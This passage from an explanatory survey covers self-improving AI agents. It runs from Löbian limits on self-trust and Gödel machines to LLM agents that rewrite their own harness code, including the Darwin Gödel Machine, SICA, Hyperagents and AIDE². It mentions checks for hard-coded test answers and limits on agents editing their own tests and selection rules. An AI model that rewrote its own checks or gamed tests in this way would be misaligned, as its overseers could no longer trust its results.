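The fourth robot can still act on its own proofs, but it can't approve a successor like itself. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones this. A designer could also combine all the numbered theories into one, and a robot using it could approve a successor with any Tₙ. The robot then has to choose a particular n, and the countdown starts from there. Continuing the series beyond this combined theory doesn't help, because any chain of descending steps ends, however high it starts.

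The countdown also works against self-improvement, since each generation can prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff look for ways around this. One of them, which they call parametric polymorphism, gives every generation the same theory, which contains an unspecified whole number κ. If a successor proves a statement about κ, an agent may conclude the corresponding statement about κ − 1. The countdown remains, but no agent has a specific number to count down from. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard such methods as only a partial answer and leave open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it is uncertain about the world.

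Too much trust also causes trouble. *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014) describes an agent that has to press a button eventually. It presses the button only if it can't prove that a later version of itself will do so. If it trusts its later versions' proofs, it can argue that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a still later version will, and that in both cases the button gets pressed. So the agent waits. Each later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The countdown prevents it, because an agent that has run out of theories to trust has to press the button itself.

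### Trusting probabilities

An agent that assigns probabilities to statements may not need a reflection principle for proofs, because accurate beliefs about its own probabilities would be enough. But these beliefs cannot be exactly accurate. Let G be the sentence "the agent gives G a probability below one half". If the agent gave G a probability of 0.3 and knew it, it would be certain that G was true, so its probability for G would have to be 1. Similarly, an agent that knew it gave G a probability of 0.7 would be certain that G was false, and would have to give it a probability of 0.

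Paul Christiano and colleagues found in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a slightly weaker requirement is possible:

```
if a < p(P) < b, then p("a < p(P) < b") = 1
```

The agent is certain that its probability for P lies in any open interval that contains it, but it need not know the exact value. It can then give G a probability of exactly one half. It knows that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer pair of bounds around one half, but not whether it is below one half.

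Christiano and colleagues prove only that such an assignment of probabilities exists, and no program can compute it. Fallenstein reported in 2014 that an agent reasoning this way could still put off pressing the button forever.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. Their algorithm sets a price for each sentence every day. The price is the sentence's probability, and a share pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The prices must prevent any efficient trading strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues show that such prices have many of the properties one would want from a reasoner that hasn't had time to work everything out.

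Self-trust is one of these properties. Suppose today's price for "the trillionth decimal of π is 7" is 10 cents. Today's price on the assumption that the price will be above 99 cents on some much later day should be at least about 99 cents. The algorithm therefore relies on its later prices without knowing what they will be, as Vingean reflection requires. It also comes to assign a high probability to the claim that its underlying theory will produce no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even for very long proofs. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because a high probability isn't a proof. The price of the claim that the theory is consistent, with no limit on proof length, stays below one dollar forever.

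These guarantees hold only in the long run. The errors shrink towards zero, but the theorem sets no useful limit on the error on any particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on real problems. It produces only beliefs, so an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself still needs a rule for turning them into actions.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses actions. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The paper credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and it proves some first tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

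Demski and colleagues consider agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In one version, it chooses a whole policy at once, which specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on what the agent outwardly does. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the two are equally good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

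This result is correct but not very informative, as Demski and colleagues admit, because an agent that decides everything in one calculation has no later self to trust. A more realistic agent makes each choice as it comes up, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the chance that its other self chooses green is less than one in three, it will choose red, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that the more realistic agent has no such reason only by assuming that problems like this don't arise, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

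They then replace that assumption with narrower ones. Each self-modification may change only one later choice, and it may not force further self-modifications. The agent must also expect that letting its other self work out the best action is at least as good as any action it could fix in advance. This last condition comes closest to Vingean reflection, but it assumes the agent knows that its later calculation will come out well. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, allows that expectation to be wrong by a small amount. The error carries over to the final result without growing, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most that amount. For the agent to tile in the long run, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, at a common rate for all the later choices that a modification might affect.

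None of this work covers an agent that rewrites how it reasons. Demski and colleagues formalize self-modification as a change in which action the agent takes after a given observation. They say a more realistic treatment would have the agent edit its source code.

### Does the obstacle stop the Gödel machine?

Schmidhuber's machine has to prove a target theorem about one particular program, and it can prove many such theorems without proving that everything it proves is true. In the world with the lever, for example, `switchprog` can delete the proof searcher and press the lever forever. The new program never proves anything, so the machine doesn't have to show that the new program's proofs are correct. People often prove facts about particular programs, although no method works for all programs.

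The obstacle matters when the new program will go on to rewrite itself. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the time the change takes. But finding the next rewrite sooner helps only if that rewrite is good, and the machine hasn't found it yet. The machine can prove that the new searcher will make only changes that the searcher has proved useful. To conclude that those changes really will be useful, the machine needs the reflection principle, and Löb's theorem blocks that step. It might get around this by showing that both versions would make the same later changes at the same times, and that the saved time would go to e.

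Schmidhuber also considers what prevents later changes from being destructive. He answers that u covers the machine's whole future, so a proof that a rewrite is useful also proves that it is good for all the later rewrites it leads to. That is correct, but it makes the proof harder to find, because the proof has to cover changes whose own proofs don't exist yet.

A machine with a finite life will never find a proof longer than some number of symbols, n, so it only needs to trust proofs within that limit. For any fixed n and any sentence P, T can prove "if P has a proof of at most n symbols, then P" by checking every string up to that length. If one of them is a proof of P, then T proves P, and if none is, the statement is trivially true. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't strictly rule out self-trust for such a machine. But the number of strings grows exponentially with n, so these checks would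 take far longer than the search they were meant to justify.

Schmidhuber argues that the limits of provability "should not worry us", since humans can't do much about a rewrite whose value nobody can prove. This argument is less convincing for the Löbian obstacle than for other unprovable statements, because a designer who believes the machine's axioms also believes that they are consistent, and can approve a faster searcher that the machine has to reject. The designer could add the reflection principle as a new axiom, moving the machine from T₀ to T₁ and letting it approve one more generation of searcher.

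A designer might instead prevent the machine from modifying its proof searcher, as Marcus Hutter did in two earlier systems. The machine then never has to approve a new searcher, but it also can't speed up the old one. Schmidhuber estimates that this makes Hutter's systems slower by constant factors that are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

If the axioms are true, the obstacle makes a Gödel machine too cautious, so it would miss good rewrites but would not adopt bad ones. Nobody has built such a machine because problems with the search and the axioms stop the project long before this obstacle matters.

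### Knowing when a learned program is right

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) identifies a different limit on what an agent can certify. Lu considers an agent that learns a procedure from a teacher and asks when the agent can safely do without the teacher.

In one of Lu's examples, the answer for each number depends on its three lowest binary digits. The agent knows that some of these digits count, but not which ones, and that the answer is 1 when an odd number of the digits that count are 1. In fact, the lowest two count. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that counts only the third-lowest digit gives the same three answers but is wrong for the number 1. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 instead would have identified the correct rule.

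Here the questions that settle the matter are easy to identify. Lu proves that no program can find such a set of questions for every family of rules, even when the family contains only two programs. If the two programs always agree, a search for an input on which they differ never ends. The proof relies on the halting problem, Turing's result that no program can always tell whether another will stop, and does not use Löb's theorem. Lu adds that the result puts no upper limit on practical improvement.

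In Lu's experiments, certainty was also much harder to reach than a low error rate. When only 1% of the inputs came from the full range of cases, an agent that watched the inputs could certify its rule completely in 4.83% of trials. An agent that only had to show an error rate of at most 2% dismissed its teacher in 90.67% of trials. Its error rate never exceeded 2%, although its rule could still be wrong on rare inputs.

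## How do AI agents built on language models rewrite their own code, and how well does it work?

Since 2023, researchers have built agents that change their own code and then run tests to see whether the change helped, whereas a Gödel machine must first prove that a change is worthwhile. Several of these agents have more than doubled their scores on programming tasks.

Each agent combines a language model with a harness. The model takes a text and produces a continuation of it, but it can't open a file or run a command by itself. The harness is the ordinary program code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and loops over its outputs. If the model's output contains a request for a file, the harness reads the file and puts the contents in the next prompt. The harness is itself a program, so an agent that can edit code can edit its own harness. Most of these systems run some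 version of this loop:

```
test the first agent on a set of tasks
repeat:
    choose one of the agents made so far
    have a language model read its harness and its failures
        and propose a change
    make the change, which gives a new agent
    test the new agent on the tasks
    keep it or discard it, depending on the result
```

The agent changes only its harness, not the model's weights, which are the numbers the model acquired in training. Ren and colleagues say that changing the harness is typically faster than retraining the model and easier to undo.

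### Forerunners

EURISKO, a Lisp program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, stored its problem-solving rules as Lisp objects that it could alter and test. Ren and colleagues point out that its success depended heavily on its user, who had to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Later systems rely instead on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring.

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer around a short program called an improver. The improver takes a solution to some problem, asks the language model GPT-4 for better versions, and returns the one that scores highest on a utility function. An improver is also a program, so it can work on its own text:

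```
I(t) = I(t−1) applied to the text of I(t−1)
```

An improver's utility is how well it improves solutions to other problems. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), GPT-4 produced substantial improvements less often when given an English description of the utility function instead of its source code.

Gödel Agent (2024) changes its own code by monkey patching while it runs. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison point out that Gödel Agent's tools modify only small parts of the agent, and that its developers tested it on language and mathematics questions. The Self-Taught Optimizer worked on small algorithmic puzzles. Neither system could take on arbitrary software engineering tasks, so neither could work on its whole codebase as an ordinary software project.

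### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests because they thought that most changes can't, in practice, be proven to help. For example, a new testing tool may help an agent built on one language model but confuse an agent built on another.

The researchers used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a description of a problem in a real Python project and has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot's tasks are smaller, cover several programming languages, and mostly involve writing a single file.

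The starting agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another that could view or overwrite a file, but only the whole file at once. One round of the SWE-bench run went like this:

1. The system chose a parent from its archive, which at first held only the starting agent.
2. OpenAI's o1 model read the parent's code and the record of a task it had failed, and proposed one general improvement. It wrote the proposal in the form of a request to a software developer.
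3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out the request on its own code. The result was a child.
4. The system tested the child on 10 tasks. A child that could still edit code got 50 more, and if it solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two so far, another 140.
5. Every child that could still edit code went into the archive with its score, even if the score was lower than its parent's.

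In step 2, o1's input also included the hidden tests for the failed task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found none that hard-coded the answers.

The choice of parent in step 1 is random, with odds that favour agents with high scores and few children. Leaving out agents with perfect scores, each agent's weight is:

```
s      = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5)))
weight = s / (1 + number of children that can edit code)
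```

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. In an archive of four agents, the rule might work out as follows:

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 29% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |

An agent that scores 40% and has no children is more likely to become a parent than one that scores 50% and has four. Even the weakest agent has a small chance of being chosen, because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible. The best agent in the SWE-bench run had two such drops in its ancestry, at rounds 4 and 56.

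After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, where the agents solved the test tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The small set was no easier for the starting agent. The final gap between the two sets most likely arose because picking the best of many agents by their results on a few dozen tasks favours agents that were lucky on those tasks.

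The changes are ones a programmer might have made. The final agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. They made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and had a language model choose the best one. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot.

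### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributed, Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system without it:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (small set) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; parent is the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

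The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad edit damaged the agent that had to make all later edits, and the score hardly moved.

When the starting agent made every edit, the agents it edited improved but the editor did not, so this version did not modify itself in the strict sense. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two thirds of the full system's 30, so much of the benefit came from an ordinary search for a better harness. The other 11 points suggest that improved agents also made better edits. So does the proportion of children that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% in this version. But the full run cost more than twice as much as this one, and it is hard to know how much the results of such expensive runs would vary. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did repeat the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation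 of 2.3 points.

### SICA and the tasks that did not improve

SICA, the self-improving coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues built at about the same time, also edits its whole codebase. It always uses the best agent so far to make the next edit. To decide which agent is best, it counts cost and time as well as correct answers:

```
U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s)
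```

The formula halves the value for an agent that reaches the time limit on a problem. An agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for $2 gets 0.83, and one that solves it in 290 seconds for $8 gets 0.56. An agent that fails after 30 seconds, having spent $1, still gets 0.45, only 0.11 less than the slower success.

The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for a helper that handled difficult reasoning. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its score on 50 SWE-bench problems rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, although it fell from 44% to 27% in round 13 before peaking in round 14. With only 50 problems, chance can easily move a score by seven points, but the overall rise is too large to explain that way. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, the gain was much smaller, from 65% to 71%.

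Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement on SWE-bench to faster file editing, which let the agent finish within the five-minute limit. That limit had kept the first agent's score below what one would expect from its language model.

Robeyns and colleagues also tried the system on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found little improvement. The starting agent averaged 76% on the two. By itself, o3-mini scores 87% and 79% at its high reasoning setting, an average of 83%, so the harness may have lowered the agent's scores. In many runs the main agent passed the question to the o3-mini helper. Some rounds added steps to encourage careful reasoning, and the researchers suspect that these interrupted the model's own way of reasoning.

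Another weakness was that later rounds tended to produce variations on the first proposals, even when those were poor. Some early proposals, for example, focused too much on keeping copies of open files.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine is built on the assumption that a high-scoring agent is also a promising parent. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that an agent's score often doesn't match its promise as a parent. It proposes judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

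Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants have solved 9 of 40. Agent B has solved 8 of 20, and its descendants 26 of 40. A is the better parent by its own score, but the Huxley machine would rank B higher because B's clade (the agent and its descendants) has 34 successes in 60, while A's has 21. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), which borrows this measure, explains that the measure gives credit to edits that don't raise the score immediately.

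Records this short are unreliable, so the machine does not simply take the agent with the highest rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule. For each agent, the machine draws a random number from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1:

```
Beta(κ × (1 + successes in the clade), κ × (1 + failures in the clade))
```

The machine then edits the agent with the highest draw. With κ equal to 1, the draws for A centre on about 0.35 and those for B on about 0.56. Each agent's curve narrows as its results accumulate, so an agent with few results has a wide curve and still gets an occasional chance. The machine chooses which agent to test next by the same method, using each agent's own record. It saves a good deal of computing time by not testing every new agent in full before making another.

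According to the paper's theorem, for coding agents and under certain assumptions, anyone who knew the true value of every clade could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. A Gödel machine also judges a rewrite by all the later rewrites it leads to. But a clade's true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet. The real system can only estimate it from the few descendants it has made and tested, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its decisions will be close to a Gödel machine's.

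In experiments, the Huxley machine did better than earlier methods on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less processor time. Its final agent was developed with GPT-5-mini. When run with the stronger GPT-5 on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, the agent matched the best human-designed agents whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked.

### Comparing runs before editing

In the Darwin and Huxley machines, each edit responds to a single failure. Liu and colleagues argue that this wastes the archive, which holds records of many agents' attempts at many tasks. Their Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley machine's rules for choosing parents and adds two kinds of edit, each based on a comparison.

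The machine can show the model two runs by the same agent and prompt it to find a weakness they share. For example, if an agent fails one task that depends on its search, editing and testing routines and another that depends on testing, memory and retrying, the testing routine is the most likely cause, because it is the only one the two tasks share. The machine can also show the model runs of the same task by two agents from different branches of the family tree. If one agent succeeded, the model identifies what that agent did differently and adapts it to the failed agent's code. This comparison requires agents to attempt some of the same tasks, so the machine gives preference to tasks that some agent has already failed.

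Liu and colleagues support the design with a mathematical model in which a harness is a row of parts, each working or faulty, and a task succeeds only if all the parts it needs work. If 4 of 20 parts are faulty and a task needs 3 parts chosen at random, the agent succeeds with probability (16/20)³, or about 51%. They prove that comparisons make an edit more likely to fix a faulty part, provided the comparison is sound. In the example, this means that a single fault caused both failures. If the editing routine caused one and memory the other, the comparison would point to the wrong part. Their simulations also assume that comparison has this advantage, so they show how much it would help, but real experiments are needed to show that it exists.

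The machine's experimental results are among the highest for any of these systems. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, it raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%, above GPT-5's published score. The same harness scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Editing the improver

The Darwin machine can edit its coding tools, but it never changes the human-written step in which o1 reads a failure and proposes an improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) see this fixed step as a bottleneck. The design works for programming because editing the agent's own harness is also programming. An agent that writes poetry could become a better poet without getting better at modifying its own code. Adding a second improver to improve the first would leave the second one fixed.

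A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. The initial task agent makes one call to a language model. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and is told it can modify anything. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent had also made its improvement procedure editable. Hyperagents combine an editable improvement procedure with the Darwin machine's archive.

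Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that the new system, which was not designed for programming, gained about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin machine. It did significantly better than the unadapted Darwin machine at predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and at designing rewards for training robots, but not significantly better than a version adapted to those tasks. Its meta agents added a lasting memory and a record of performance over time, neither of which the researchers had built in.

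The system does not change its tests, which people wrote. In the main experiments, it also could not change the human-written rule for choosing parents, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report some preliminary work on letting it do so. They say their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) keeps more of the system fixed. One language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, uses a harness to play text-based games, rewrites that harness, and rewrites the strategy for making such rewrites. The code that runs this last step never changes. Zhou switches off the model's extended reasoning during play and leaves it on during rewriting, so that any gain in play must come from the harness. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in one set of games, BabyAI, and by 15.0 to 33.0 points in three others. It didn't improve at all in NLE,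 which is based on the difficult game NetHack. Zhou attributes this to the model playing too badly for the results to show which rewrites were better.

### An agent for AI research

Companies already use agents for parts of their AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system intended to improve such an agent. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly edits code to raise a score, for example by improving how a program trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the research agent.

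Two precautions make the results more convincing than most. Every research agent gets the same amount of money for each task, so it can't improve its result just by making more attempts. The outer loop also judges each agent on data that it never sees while working, so an agent that fits its solution too closely to the visible score will do badly on the hidden one.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, a research agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites and also produced improvements.

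The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent equalled or beat AIDE-human on all four, including one that involved improving a physics-based weather forecasting program, which was unlike anything in the original tasks. An earlier agent from the same run beat the final one on the weather benchmark and one other, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

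AIDE-human wrote all 99 rewrites in the main run and stayed the same throughout, although Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. The setup is similar to the version of the Darwin machine in which the starting agent makes every edit. It shows that an AI system can improve an already good agent, but the improved agent had no part in improving itself.

### How much comes from the language model?

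Zhang, Hu and colleagues put other language models into the Darwin machine's harnesses without further editing. The harnesses kept their advantage, so they had not merely adapted to the habits of one model.

| Benchmark | Language model | Starting harness | Final harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
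| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

They conclude that the improvements carry over from one model to another. This is clearly true on SWE-bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained even more than the model used in the run, but hardly true on Polyglot, where each of the Claude models solved only about three more tasks out of 225. The choice of model also matters a lot on Polyglot. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unchanged starting harness gave 32.0%, slightly more than 80 rounds of editing achieved with o3-mini.

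The harnesses also carried over between benchmarks, though unequally. The one developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one developed on Polyglot. But the Polyglot harness raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. This is plausibly because SWE-bench tasks involve large projects, so they need most of what Polyglot tasks require and much more.

The Huxley machine's result with GPT-5 and the Mendel machine's with DeepSeek-V4-Pro are harder to interpret. In each case, a harness developed with one model did very well with a stronger one, but the stronger model would have done better in almost any harness. The new harness's contribution is the difference it makes to the stronger model's performance.

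How much an agent gains also depends on how bad it was to begin with, since a better agent has less room to improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave their first agent an editor that could only replace whole files, and SICA's first agent kept running out of time. In the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Live-SWE-agent, which makes new tools for itself while working on a task, started at 70.6% on SWE-bench Verified and rose to 75.4%. The systems in the survey used different models and sometimes different subsets of the tasks, so the figures don't show which method is best.

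Letting agents edit their own code may be no better than simply spending more on each task. Many of the discovered harnesses make several attempts and choose among them, which doesn't require a self-modifying agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that their better agents cost more to run, though some expensive ones did worse than cheaper ones. Zhou cites a 2026 evaluation which found that automatic changes to a harness may do no better than this kind of extra effort, and may fit the test tasks too closely. AIDE² is the best answer to this objection so far, because it fixed the budget and used new benchmarks.

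### Is a better agent also a better improver?

Self-improvement could speed up only if improved agents were better at making the next improvement. To test this directly, researchers could have an early agent and a late one each edit the same third agent many times, then compare the results. This would take a lot of testing, because each result requires a full round.

The Darwin machine's comparison with a fixed editor offers some indirect evidence that, at least in programming, agents that are better at their tasks are also better at rewriting themselves. The connection can't be very reliable, though, because the Huxley machine paper found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Zhou also mentions research that treats the ability to write a useful update to a harness as separate from the ability to benefit from one.

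Hyperagents come closest to the direct test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents still produced better graders effectively. When the researchers transferred the two parts separately, nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The hyperagents had therefore learned something general about improving agents, though it may be as simple as keeping good notes.

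Srikanth and colleagues replaced AIDE-human in the outer loop with one of their discovered research agents. It kept finding improvements that the system accepted. But the results varied so much, and repeating the experiment was so expensive, that they couldn't tell whether it was better than AIDE-human at making improvements.

### Using information better and getting more of it

An editing tool that replaces one line instead of a whole file helps an agent make better use of what the model can already do, but it gives the agent no new information about the bug it is trying to fix. A test result does add information, because it shows which of two harnesses works better, and the system might have had no other way to find out. Lu's theory of self-improving agents formalizes a related distinction.

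Lu shows that rewriting its own code can't take an agent beyond the yes-or-no problems that some program could already solve with the same sources of answers, given unlimited time and memory. This holds even if the agent rewrites the code that it uses to improve itself, as long as a program could compute each revision using only those sources. Adding a finite amount of data, such as training examples or an archive of test results, doesn't extend the limit either, because a program could contain the data. To solve problems beyond this limit, the agent would need a new source that could answer unlimited questions, and whose answers no program could work out in full from the existing sources. For an ordinary computer, a source that could always tell whether a program will stop would be enough.

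This limit matters little in practice because, for an ordinary computer, C(A) already contains every problem that any program can solve, including any that a far better agent would solve. The difficulty is finding the right program, and test results help with that. In Lu's terms, the Darwin machine gains information that helps it choose a program from an unchanged class.

In one of Lu's small experiments, an agent revises how it gathers information. It again learns a rule from a teacher, this time with 12 features that might matter, and it can rewrite the program that chooses its questions. It needs 12 answers to be certain of the rule whichever program it uses, so rewriting the program can only make the early answers more useful. After a change in which inputs were common, an agent that kept revising its program could be sure of its answer for an average of 50% of inputs while it was still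 learning, compared with 9% for an agent with a fixed program. A simple method that picked the most useful next question from a current sample of inputs did better than both, and took less computation than the revising agent.

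## Do these agents meet the requirements for reasoning about oneself?

Agents that rewrite their own code get better at some tasks, but that doesn't show whether they can reason about themselves in Smith's sense. Smith was writing about a program and its interpreter, long before these agents existed, and it is less obvious what an agent's interpreter is. Any comparison below without a cited source is therefore interpretation.

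### Three layers

Suppose a user tells an agent to "make the failing test pass". The harness and the language model together carry out this instruction, while a programming language runtime, usually Python's, executes the harness's code.

The Python runtime interprets the harness, and the harness and model together interpret the user's instruction. Treating the instruction as the program fits these agents better, because an agent that edits its harness changes how it will carry out later instructions. The layers don't form a neat tower, though, because the model usually runs beside the harness, on another company's computers, and exchanges only text with it.

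| Layer | Darwin Gödel Machine | Gödel Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python runtime | uses it without changing it | uses it to replace functions in memory | uses it without changing it |
| Harness | reads and edits the source files | reads and replaces parts of the running code | reads and edits the source files, including the improver |
| Model's weights | can't read or change them | can't read or change them | can't read or change them |

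Zhang, Zhao and colleagues mention several systems that update a model's weights using data the model generated, but their own hyperagents use closed models whose weights don't change.

### Is source code a theory of the agent?

Source code can serve as an embedded theory, since Smith's own was the text of the 3-Lisp interpreter. An agent can put its harness's code in a prompt, and the model's general knowledge of Python is often enough to work out what an edit to the file viewer would do. That knowledge comes from other people's programs and is stored in weights that the agent can't inspect. Still, the code and the knowledge together make a fairly good theory of the harness.

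The trouble is that every harness contains a line like this:

```
reply = model(prompt)
```

In Smith's terms the theory absorbs the model, since it uses the model to explain what the model does. 3-Lisp also absorbs things, such as the memory that stores its programs. But a reader can predict from the text of `reduce` what 3-Lisp will do with `(+ x 3)`, while no one can predict from the line above whether the agent will open the right file. The theory leaves out a large part of what determines the agent's behaviour. On the Polyglot benchmark, switching to another model in the unedited harness helped slightly more than 80 rounds of editing the harness did.

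These agents do have records of that behaviour. A hyperagent's improver has access to all earlier agents and their test results, so it can find that a change raised the score even if it has no explanation of why the model responded well to it. Similarly, a person may know that he works badly after lunch, which is useful but doesn't explain how he works.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a more explicit self-description, in which an agent keeps a structured record of its goals, abilities, limits, uncertainty and history. The model could summarise this record, but outside services would write the most important fields. For example, a scheduler would supply the state of the current task, and benchmark results would supply the estimates of ability. The paper does not present a working system, and even if someone built one, the record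 would describe the model only from the outside.

### Edits that take effect now or later

Suppose an agent is thirty steps into a repair when its transcript shows that its file viewer cuts off long lines. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves the viewer unchanged until the run ends. It may then produce a child with a better viewer, but the child starts as a new program. Gödel Agent can replace the viewer in memory, so the next call uses the new version and the agent keeps the conversation so far. This is closer to Smith's goal of having a computation resume from an altered description of itself.

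The slower method is more dependable in the other direction, from the system to its description. A new process loads all its code from files, so at that moment the files describe it accurately. A patch in memory leaves the source file out of date, and a faulty patch can stop the process that would have to repair it. Smith allowed for delay in a causal connection. The Darwin machine has such a connection, but it links one agent to the next and doesn't change a computation already under way.

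Neither agent can intervene while the model is computing a reply. The harness can change the prompt beforehand and the text afterwards, so it can't act on anything smaller than a whole reply. By contrast, a 3-Lisp program can intervene when a single variable is looked up.

For ordinary programs, a still closer watch is possible. Valitutti and Trautteur (2017), in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, object that reflection normally occupies only a small part of a program's run. They modified a Lisp meta-circular interpreter to do the following at every step:

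1. Execute the program's next instruction as usual.
2. Obtain the code of that instruction.
3. Execute the instruction again in a second, parallel process, along with an extra instruction that can inspect the whole program.

The second process keeps up with the first throughout the run. But the prototype doesn't feed changes made in the second process back to the original program, so it has only half of a causal connection. Valitutti and Trautteur also consider efficiency a crucial open issue, because all the inspection has to happen within each step.

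### Where the changes come from

In the Darwin machine, the step that proposes changes examines the parent's code and the record of a finished task. This is a reasonable vantage point on the harness, detached because the run is over but close enough to show each command and reply. Neither the code nor the record shows what happened inside the model.

Hyperagents can edit this step, which is fixed in the Darwin machine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues put the improver inside the program it edits to avoid an infinite regress of improvers. Smith instead accepted the regress and built 3-Lisp's tower on it.

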